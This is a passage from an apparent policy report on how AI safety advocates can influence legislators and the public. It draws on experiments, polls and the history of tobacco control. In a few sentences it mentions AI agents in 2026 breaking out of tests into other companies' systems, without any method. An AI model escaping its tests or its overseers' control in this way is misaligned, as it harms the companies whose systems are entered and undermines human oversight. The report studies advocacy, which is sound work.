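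The theme made no difference either, as legislators in both parties were as interested in ethical harms as in competition. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more, as did states that had not yet passed any AI law. Advocates would like to reach states that are new to the subject, but those with few staff are less likely to answer.

The percentages are relative, which can make the effects seem larger than they are. If 5 percent of offices had responded to the plain email, a 34 percent increase would bring that to 6.7 percent. The emails also contained different links, and one about a wrongful arrest is more tempting to click than one to a think tank's home page. In many offices, the person who clicked was probably an aide.

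Most importantly, Schiff and Schiff measured whether legislators paid attention to the emails, but not how they voted on AI bills or whether the emails changed their opinions. Attention has some value, since many proposals fail because nobody looks at them. But a legislator may open a story about facial recognition and then decide that the police need better software rather than a new law.

Research on other subjects shows this caution is needed. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about drug addiction, sent to legislators who had already taken up the subject. Its results fit those of Schiff and Schiff. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, measured support rather than attention and found that stories could lower state legislators'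 backing for childcare policies.

*Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (2022) reports a trial in which researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators information about childhood trauma and its later effects on mental health. Adding economic figures for the legislator's own state made Democrats more likely to open the email but had no such effect on Republicans.

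Safety advocates should be careful about applying the AI experiment's results to frontier models, because Williams's arrest had already happened to an identifiable person, whereas most of the dangers that frontier rules address are predictions. The break-ins of 2026 could supply better stories, but nobody has tested them. Industry opponents can use the method too, since the story about China is close to the one they tell.

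The politics of AI have also changed since the emails went out, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Most legislators then had no position on AI, and few lobbyists were asking them to take one. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) used a survey of 129 state legislators and found that the issue had since become more partisan and attracted more lobbying. Nobody appears to have published a new field experiment on lawmakers and AI in 2025 or 2026, so the only direct test predates these changes.

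### A bill that is five votes short

Even a real effect on votes may not change the law. Suppose an AI audit bill has 46 supporters in a chamber of 100, five short of the 51 it needs. A safety group arranges calls from constituents, as the Michigan coalition did. The table shows the average number of votes gained, which is the number of members who get calls multiplied by the effect of the calls. The first column of results uses the Michigan estimate, rounded to 12 percentage points. The others assume that calls work half or a quarter as well on a more contested bill.

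| Members who get calls | 12-point effect | 6-point effect | 3-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 12 votes | 6 votes | 3 votes |
| 50 | 6 votes | 3 votes | 1.5 votes |
| 20 | 2.4 votes | 1.2 votes | 0.6 votes |

If the effect is as large as in Michigan, the group could pass the bill by reaching half the chamber. If it is half as large, the group has to reach nearly everyone, and if it is a quarter as large, even that isn't enough on average. The group would do better if it could identify the undecided members and call only them. The task would also be easier with New Hampshire's 20-point effect, since reaching 25 members would gain five votes.

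These calculations assume that opponents do nothing. An industry group that sees the bill gaining votes can arrange its own calls, including from constituents who fear for their jobs. The calculations also assume that the bill has reached a final vote and is only a few votes short. A bill that is 20 votes short would fail in every row of the table. Contact alone therefore decides the outcome only when the vote is close, the issue gets so little attention that a few calls matter, and opponents don't organize calls of their own. Advocates may find such votes more often in state legislatures than in Congress.

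### Long relationships and election threats

Experimenters can assign an email, a phone call or a half-hour meeting, but they can't easily assign a ten-year friendship between a lobbyist and a committee chairman, or the hope of a well-paid job after leaving Congress. A 2022 experiment by Christian Grose and colleagues suggests that the setting matters, because lobbyists who took legislative staff to dinner changed the legislators' public positions, while those who made their case in the capitol building did not. Years of such dinners might have a much larger effect than one.

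The experiments also tend to leave out the most important legislators. In the Northern state, the college's lobbyist insisted on contacting the party leaders himself, so Camp and colleagues could not include them in the random draw. They add that their lobbyists arrived late, when the bills were mostly written. A lobbyist may achieve more by suggesting a clause to the person drafting a bill, or by persuading a chairman not to schedule it, but a count of cosponsors would not measure either.

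Threats to spend money in elections are even harder to study. No super PAC would let a researcher choose at random which senators it attacks, and random selection still wouldn't create an unthreatened group for comparison. When Leading the Future spends millions against one candidate, every other legislator can read about it. Research on donations has a similar problem. Kalla and Broockman note that a legislator may treat a potential donor well in the hope of a first gift, or to keep the donor from giving to a rival. Comparing legislators who received donations with those who didn't would miss this.

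The null results for lobbyists' briefings are therefore poor evidence that the AI industry is wasting its money, because briefings are among the cheaper things it buys and the expensive ones remain largely untested. The positive results for constituents' calls are more useful to advocates, because a small group can do almost exactly what the experimenters did.

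## Surveys and survey experiments: which experts and messages are believed

Calls from constituents can change legislators' votes, but people call only about issues they care about, and only if they believe whoever is warning them. Polls measure how many Americans want AI rules and whom they trust. Survey experiments also test messages by showing different ones to randomly chosen respondents and comparing their answers.

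### What Americans want

In October 2026, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a Democratic-aligned pollster, but nonpartisan pollsters got similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 percent of Republicans. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred faster development.

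Specific rules are even more popular. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 percent supported making companies disclose safety test results, and 80 percent supported a federal power to block a risky system. The second rule would cost developers far more than the first, so the small gap suggests that most respondents weren't thinking much about cost.

The wording of a question also affects how many people support a slowdown. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported that 55 percent of respondents to a September Reuters/Ipsos poll called a slowdown in AI development a good thing. A week later, nearly eight in ten told Quinnipiac University that they favoured slowing or stopping development to understand the risks better (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026).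 Quinnipiac's question included a reason to agree, and many of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure.

The industry's argument about China has some public support. Quinnipiac found that 69 percent of respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China. But when Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose a priority, 73 percent chose safe and responsible development and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

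In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Confidence in the government also depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the Republican share fell from 70 to 61 percent. Low trust in government could hurt advocates, because *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trust the government more are more likely to favour AI regulation.

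When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts from outside government and industry, 33 percent chose a new federal agency, and 21 percent chose AI companies. Americans also tend to trust scientists in general. In October 2024, 76 percent told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in them.

### Wide but shallow support

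People treat AI as pressing when a poll asks only about it, but far fewer choose it as a priority from a list of issues. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that 77 percent of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. When Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21 percent included AI, compared with 61 percent for inflation. The share choosing AI had still tripled from 7 percent in December 2025, with most of the growth after August.

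Congress had noticed little of this by spring. In April, 6 percent of senior congressional staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93 percent expected inflation to be. Just before the election, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran topped voters' list of issues in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

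A legislator can safely ignore a majority whose votes don't depend on the issue. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters, of whom 198,000 want more AI regulation. If 1 percent of those would change their vote over it, the legislator risks losing 1,980 votes by opposing a safety bill. If supporting the bill leads a super PAC to run advertisements that turn 1 percent of all voters against the legislator, the loss is 3,000 votes. Gun control is the best-known example. In April 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to expand the checks got 54 votes in the Senate and needed 60.

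Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. Schattschneider's theory would suggest that a party could gain by taking up AI safety, but voters also have no party to punish for neglecting it.

People feel more strongly about data centres. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed having one built near them, and 48 percent were strongly opposed. A data centre has neighbours who can object, and a county board can refuse it a permit. No local group has a similar stake in audits of frontier models, so supporters of audits have to persuade people that a harm they can't see is worth calling an official about.

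### Telling people what scientists agree on

Climate campaigners have long tried to build support for action by telling people that scientists agree climate change is real. The theory, called the gateway belief model, is that people who learn of this agreement become more convinced that the problem is real, then more worried, and then more supportive of action.

The largest international test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues. They recruited 10,527 people online. One group read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, a second group also read that 88 percent call it a crisis, and a comparison group read neither statement.

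The 97 percent message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who read it gave a more accurate answer than about 68 percent of those who hadn't. It changed people's own beliefs about climate change much less, by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and had no detectable direct effect on support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" made no difference. The message worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less and on people on the political right, so it at least didn't divide people further.

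Telling people what experts agree on can sometimes change what they do. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90 percent trusted the vaccines, while most of the public thought far fewer did. They told a random part of a sample of 2,101 people the true figure. Vaccination in that group rose by about four percentage points, and the gap lasted for the nine months of the study. A doctor's opinion can settle the personal choice to get vaccinated, but support for a carbon tax or an AI licensing law also depends on what a person thinks about prices, freedom and government.

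### Scientists who take sides

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear losing the public's trust. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, tested whether advocacy has that effect on 1,235 American adults. Each read one of six social media posts by an invented climate scientist. The mildest reported a finding about carbon dioxide. Three others described the risks, weighed the policy options or called for action in general. The last two urged a particular policy, either limiting emissions from coal plants or building more nuclear plants.

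Respondents found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions. His credibility fell only when he called for nuclear power, and even then trust in climate scientists as a group did not change. Advocacy itself seems to do little harm to a scientist's credibility, but an unpopular or surprising proposal can damage it. The experiment used a single post, so it did not measure the effect of campaigning for years.

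Taking sides between parties is riskier. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Jiuyun Zhang showed the endorsement to a random half of 4,260 Americans. Trump supporters who saw it trusted the journal much less, asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' responses barely changed, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates. AI researchers would therefore be unwise to endorse congressional candidates, though they can apparently recommend an incident-reporting law without much risk.

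Who funds a study also affects how much readers trust it. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. The difference was just as large for rigorous trials as for weak ones.

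Doctors are better than most people at judging clinical trials, but they still marked down good trials because of who funded them. The public probably treats AI research the same way. Verasight found that 43 percent of respondents thought rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Advocates who disclose that a donor or an AI company pays them may also lose some trust, even when their work is sound. Disclosure is still prudent, because an opponent who finds an undisclosed grant can use it against every expert in the campaign.

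### Warning people about misleading arguments

Some psychologists think people can be "inoculated" against a misleading claim if they get a warning and a short refutation before they see it. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) tested this on 2,167 Americans in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*. The misleading claim came from a petition supposedly signed by more than 31,000 scientists who rejected human-caused global warming.

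| What respondents saw | Change in their estimate of scientific agreement |
|---|---|
| The 97 percent message alone | up 20 points |
| The petition alone | down 9 points |
| The message, then the petition | almost none |
| The message, a general warning, then the petition | up 6.5 points |
| The message, a detailed refutation, then the petition | up 13 points |

The petition eliminated the effect of the consensus message, but the detailed refutation preserved about two-thirds of it. The refutation explained that some signatures were fake and that few signers had any background in climate science.

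In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) warned people about the tactic instead of the particular claim. They told some of their 392 respondents how tobacco advertisements had used fake experts, without mentioning climate change. Those respondents were less affected when they later read about the petition. A warning like this could help a campaign that doesn't know which claim its opponents will make next.

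A larger and harsher test was much less encouraging. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti and colleagues (2024) gave 6,816 people one of six kinds of inoculation, then showed them twenty misleading statements about climate science and policy taken from real life. The statements weakened people's belief in climate change and made them feel less positive about climate action, and the inoculations gave almost no protection. One warning may not be enough against twenty claims, which is closer to what a well-funded campaign can produce.

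Inoculation can also make people more suspicious in general. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of games that teach people to spot fake news and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. A safety group that tells voters not to trust "industry experts" might also lead them to distrust its own experts, some of whom used to work in the industry.

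Inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading claim before they hear it, suits claims that are demonstrably false. Much of what AI companies argue isn't misinformation. For example, their argument that differing state laws create a patchwork of rules is a fair point that deserves a reply.

### Radical groups and moderate ones

A movement's most extreme members might embarrass its moderates or make them look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. In each experiment, all respondents read the same description of a moderate group. The researchers varied whether another group in the same movement had moderate or radical demands, and whether it used moderate or radical tactics.

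People supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. The researchers think radical tactics made the moderate group seem less extreme by comparison, and respondents identified with it more.

Some non-experimental evidence also supports this. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group, so other news could account for part of the change.

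Both results measured support for an organisation, so neither shows that radical tactics win laws. The moderate group's gain may also come with a loss elsewhere. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement that used them. Voters in an experiment are also told clearly that the two groups are separate. A television viewer who sees protesters chained to an AI company's doors may not know that a different group is asking for audits, and opponents have an incentive to present the two as one.

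Mandatory safety standards for AI already look like a moderate position. *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, offered likely voters a choice between such standards and a ban on more powerful systems. They preferred standards by 66 to 21 percent, and also preferred them to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. Advocates can present standards as the middle option by pointing to these two alternatives, without anyone resorting to destructive protest.

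### Experiments on AI warnings

Some critics of AI safety groups argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased software. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people. Respondents read headlines that described AI as a possible catastrophe, reported its present harms, or praised its benefits.

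The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. But respondents in every group worried much more about the present harms. So a coalition can include people who fear extinction and people who fear biased hiring software without one message undermining the other, though the present harms will probably attract more of the public.

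Recent polls fit this only roughly. In September 2026, 73 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill said people were "much more worried" about humans using AI to hurt others. When Navigator asked for people's top two concerns, 44 percent chose a category that combined cyberattacks and scams with weapons and threats to humanity, and 35 percent chose job losses and other economic harms. A campaign about AI-assisted cyberattacks would address a harm between the everyday and the catastrophic, and safety testing is directly relevant to such attacks.

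Fear doesn't automatically become support for a policy. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, told 2,440 Americans that experts expected AI to transform the economy by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made people expect job losses somewhat sooner, but barely changed their support for policies such as retraining workers. The climate experiments likewise changed people's beliefs but mostly not their policy preferences. The messages were a few sentences long, and support for AI regulation was already so high in most surveys that a message had little room to raise it. Advocates might do better to test whether a message makes people give AI higher priority as an issue or call their senator, which few of these experiments measured.

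Disagreement between experts is a harder problem for AI safety advocates than for climate advocates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who puts it near zero. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave about a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

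Few studies have tested how voters react when they see AI experts disagree. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, Aklin and Urpelainen found that even a small minority of dissenting scientists reduced support for environmental policy (*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, 2014). If the same is true of AI, opponents would need only one respected sceptic on each panel to reduce support for safety rules.

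Advocates can't honestly copy the 97 percent message, because no such share of AI researchers expects a catastrophe. They could look for narrower points on which experts agree. A researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still want companies to report break-ins by their own models. The public would welcome a role for experts, since 72 percent of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI products, according to Gallup figures in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

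### When the predicted harm doesn't come

Frightening the public first and adding the caveats later can make AI warnings less credible if the harm doesn't appear. Some advocates favour this approach because few voters will read a ten-page argument. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because of possible misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of any. Sceptics have cited the episode ever since as proof that AI warnings are hype.

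When an expert warns of a catastrophe that doesn't happen, how much credibility they should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that an expert is right about a danger or is an alarmist, and that the true risk is 0.1 percent if the expert is an alarmist. If the expert gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years and nothing happens, the listener should still think there is a 47 percent chance that the expert was right. If the expert gave a 90 percent chance, that falls to 9 percent. According to Lange, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the risk of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against an estimate near 10 percent.

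People may not calculate like this, and headlines often omit the number. Research on weather warnings suggests how people respond to false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. But when Dow and Cutter (1998) studied hurricane evacuations in South Carolina, earlier false alarms seemed to have little influence on whether people left.

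*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) suggests a partial remedy. Participants deciding whether to treat roads against ice trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions when they got a probability with each forecast than when they only got advice. Nobody can check an AI forecast against a hundred earlier cases, but a speaker who gives a probability, a date and the expected early signs is much less exposed to the charge of crying wolf than one who says "AI will kill us all". Smaller predictions also help. Someone who warned in 2025 that AI agents would break out of tests and into other companies' systems had a stronger case after the summer of 2026.

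A warning can also look like a false alarm because people heeded it. If companies fix a dangerous fault before release, the public sees only that nothing happened. Advocates therefore benefit from laws that make companies record such near misses.

### Company insiders as witnesses

People tend to believe a speaker who argues against their own side. *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) found that a correction about the scientific consensus persuaded people most when it came from Republican politicians. Employees of AI companies know things that outside experts don't, and they often have money at stake in the company's success. When they criticise the company, people may find them more believable for the same reason, though the experiment didn't test this.

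In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to create anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not to punish people who go public after those channels fail. One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier refused to sign such an agreement although he expected to lose his OpenAI shares, which made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take shares from former employees who refused to sign. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

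Speaking up became more contentious in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

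The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

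The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets needs rules about who may share them, and it can't waive those rules for everyone who works on safety. But it could also enforce a vague rule mainly against people whose findings it dislikes. To tell which happened here, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, and he said the document he had shared contained nothing sensitive.

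Even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues who don't know the details may become more careful about what they tell outsiders. Advocates who depend on insiders could then lose their best source just when a model becomes dangerous. A dismissed employee is also easier to discredit as a witness, because the company can call him bitter or careless and cite confidentiality when asked for proof.

Insiders have biases too. Those who speak out are probably more worried than those who stay silent, and some go on to work for rival companies or for groups that safety donors fund. A legislator should treat an insider's forecast of extinction as one expert's opinion, but give more weight to a first-hand account of a test that the company ran and didn't report. Documents are stronger evidence than either, as the tobacco whistleblowers' cases suggest.

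Advocates would be safer if they relied less on facts that people must risk their jobs to reveal. The law could give outside evaluators a right to see test results, so that employees who answer their questions would be obeying the law. Whistleblower laws could name an official to whom employees may give confidential material, which would protect the employees and keep the material secret. These measures would not make the public care more about AI, but they would give the experts it already trusts stronger evidence to report.

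## Case history: tobacco control

Federal surveys found that about 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 12 percent in 2022. The doctors, charities and volunteers who worked to reduce smoking had far less money than the tobacco companies, and for decades Congress gave the companies most of what they wanted. Advocates made their first lasting gains in town councils, where the companies' money had less influence. Their strongest evidence came from the companies' own files, which were leaked or released through lawsuits.

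### A campaign of doubt and a weak federal law

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and larger studies in 1950 supported their finding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reports that in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. That year, the heads of the biggest tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how Hill persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, because they could use research to create doubt.

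The companies could succeed without proving that smoking was safe, as long as smokers, reporters and legislators thought that scientists still disagreed. A committee that kept calling for more studies gave that impression. One tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". Some of the doubt was honest at first, because statisticians were still working out how to infer causes from surveys of patients. But the companies had confirmed the harm in their own research, which they didn't publish.

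In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Six months earlier, a public relations director at the tobacco company Brown and Williamson had told colleagues that the industry was in a "grave crisis". Kingdon would call this moment a policy window, but the companies gained more from it than the advocates did. In 1965 Congress required each pack to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this mild wording and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack.

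The 1965 law also barred states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that the companies won in the long term because this provision stopped local campaigns against advertising for 44 years. The label also helped them in court, where their lawyers could tell a jury that the smoker had read a warning on every pack.

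Glantz and colleagues think advocates made another mistake in 1970, when they worked with the companies to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Until then, a federal rule had required broadcasters that ran cigarette advertisements to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. The messages affected viewers more than the advertisements did, so the companies had reason to want both off the air. The companies moved their marketing elsewhere, and the free messages disappeared.

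### Why town councils were harder to control

In 1972 Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld suggested that cigarette smoke might also harm people who didn't smoke. This weakened the companies' best moral argument, that adults should be free to take risks with their own health. Arizona passed the first modern state law against smoking in public places in 1973, and Minnesota passed the first comprehensive one in 1975, according to Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco*. *Tobacco War* reports that a small group of activists in California went to city councils and county boards instead, and won hundreds of local ordinances.

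Industry lobbyists said they struggled to win local fights because there were too many places to cover. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, said in 1995, "We could never win at the local level." Walker Merryman, who still worked there, counted 95,000 local governments in the country and told a newspaper in 1991, "We can't be everywhere at once." Both quotations come from *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption*, a collection by Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights. A campaign group chose the quotations, and an executive who wanted a bigger budget had reason to exaggerate the threat, but the lobbyists' explanation makes economic sense.

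Suppose a state has 200 towns, and a serious lobbying effort costs $500,000 in the state capital and $25,000 in a town. Lobbying in every town would cost the industry $5 million, ten times as much as lobbying in the capital. Residents who want an ordinance already live in the towns and can easily attend a council meeting. If the industry lobbies in only some towns, advocates can win ordinances in the others and use them as examples.

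Industry lobbyists were also poor messengers. Ron Saldana of the Tobacco Institute said in 1986 that he lost all credibility once people knew whom he worked for, so he tried to stay behind the scenes. Staying behind the scenes is easier in a capital with hundreds of lobbyists than at a council meeting where everyone knows each other. Bergan's experiment with emails to New Hampshire legislators suggests that voters have more influence on politicians who represent few people.

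Councils needed pressure to act, and in the California campaigns the result seemed to depend on whether health groups committed staff and money. Each success made the next one easier, because councillors could ask a neighbouring town whether its restaurants had lost customers. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* notes that states often adopted a tobacco policy after a critical mass of their towns had done so. By 2003, about 1,650 American communities restricted public smoking, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Tobacco Settlement Has Failed to Clear the Air* (2003).

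Advocates won one clear victory in Congress during these years. Congress banned smoking on flights of up to two hours in 1988, on flights of up to six hours in 1989, and on all flights to and from the United States in 2000. Non-smokers could not leave a smoky aircraft, and flight attendants had to work in it.

### The industry's answer: state pre-emption

Tina Walls, an executive at Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, wrote in 1994 that activists were trying to "gobble up one community at a time". Her solution was state pre-emption. A typical pre-emption law set a weak standard for the whole state, such as separate smoking sections in restaurants, and barred towns from passing stricter rules, so the industry had to win only once in each state.

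Health groups faced a hard choice over weak statewide smoking bills that pre-empted local rules. If 10 percent of a state's people lived in towns with strong smoking rules and 90 percent lived where there were none, such a bill would help the 90 percent immediately, but it would also void the strong local rules and prevent towns from passing more. A national charity might accept that trade while local activists refused it. *Preemption in Tobacco Control* found that pre-emption had divided the health community and slowed the spread of local policies. Tobacco companies promoted pre-emption by using front groups, threatening lawsuits, and inserting it into bills on other subjects.

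At the peak in the 1990s, more than 31 states had some form of tobacco pre-emption, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*. These laws were hard to remove. Advocates had won full repeal of ten out of 25 state laws that pre-empted local smoke-free rules, and each repeal took 11 years on average. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* reports that when 40 states raised the legal age for buying tobacco to 21, seven of them introduced or widened pre-emption and none removed it.

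The industry did much worse when it asked voters or judges, instead of legislators, to override local smoking rules. In 1994 it spent $18.9 million on California's Proposition 188, which would have replaced local rules with a weaker state law, and 71 percent of voters rejected it. Industry-sponsored measures in Arizona, Nevada and Ohio failed in 2006. Companies also sued towns, arguing that state law or the US Constitution overrode their ordinances, but *Tobacco industry litigation to deter local public health ordinances*, by Nixon, Mahmoud and Glantz, found that the companies usually lost. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, because legislators could add a pre-emption clause to a long bill with little publicity, but companies had to defend a ballot measure in public.

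### Leaks and the discovery of documents

For forty years, smokers who sued tobacco companies almost always lost. The companies could outspend them, and jurors tended to accept the defence that smokers had chosen the risk. In the 1990s, the companies' internal documents undermined that defence.

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown and Williamson, copied thousands of pages of the tobacco company's files. In 1994, leaked copies reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco. He and his colleagues published an analysis of them in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in July 1995. According to Multinational Monitor's *What's Good for Tabacco is Bad for Public Health* (1998), the files showed that the industry had known for 30 years that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown and Williamson's former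 head of research, then criticised the company on national television.

Lawsuits revealed far more. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before the trial. This process is called discovery, and a judge can punish a company that refuses to comply. Through discovery, a critic can obtain papers that the company wrote for its own use, which lobbying cannot force it to release. But the critic first needs a case strong enough to survive the company's attempts to have it dismissed, and enough money to pay for years of legal work.

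Mississippi sued tobacco companies in 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, and most other states followed. The companies couldn't blame a state for taking the risk of smoking, as they could an individual smoker. Private lawyers did much of the work for a share of any winnings, so the states didn't have to match the companies' legal budgets.

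The documents also weakened the companies' argument that smoking was a free choice. Companies had denied through the 1980s that nicotine was addictive. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a Tobacco Institute memo warning that companies "can't defend smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'". Once a jury could read such a memo, the dispute was also about whether the companies had lied, not only about whether the science was certain.

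### The deal of 1997 and the settlement of 1998

In June 1997 the tobacco companies agreed with state attorneys general on a "global settlement" that Congress would have to put into law. The companies would accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and limits on marketing in exchange for some protection from lawsuits. The negotiators had invited one public health advocate, Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids.

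Other advocates were furious. Glantz and his allies thought any deal made in Washington would favour the industry, and wanted to keep fighting in towns, states and courts. C. Everett Koop, a former Surgeon General, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, would accept a federal law but kept demanding a stronger one. Protesters handed out leaflets that showed Myers's picture and said he was "wanted" for selling out public health. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) reports that they also falsely accused his group of expecting to make millions from the deal. Myers had made the suspicion worse by not telling important allies what he was doing.

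In 1998, a Senate committee under John McCain voted 19 to 1 for a tougher version of the deal, and President Clinton supported it. But this version would have cost the tobacco companies more and protected them less, so they withdrew their support and helped to defeat it.

That November, the companies settled with 46 states directly, after Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had made separate agreements. They promised the 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, gave up billboards, closed the Tobacco Institute and agreed to publish documents from the lawsuits. Researchers have since used those documents in many studies. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, for example, describes how companies prepared their messages to a scientific committee advising the FDA.

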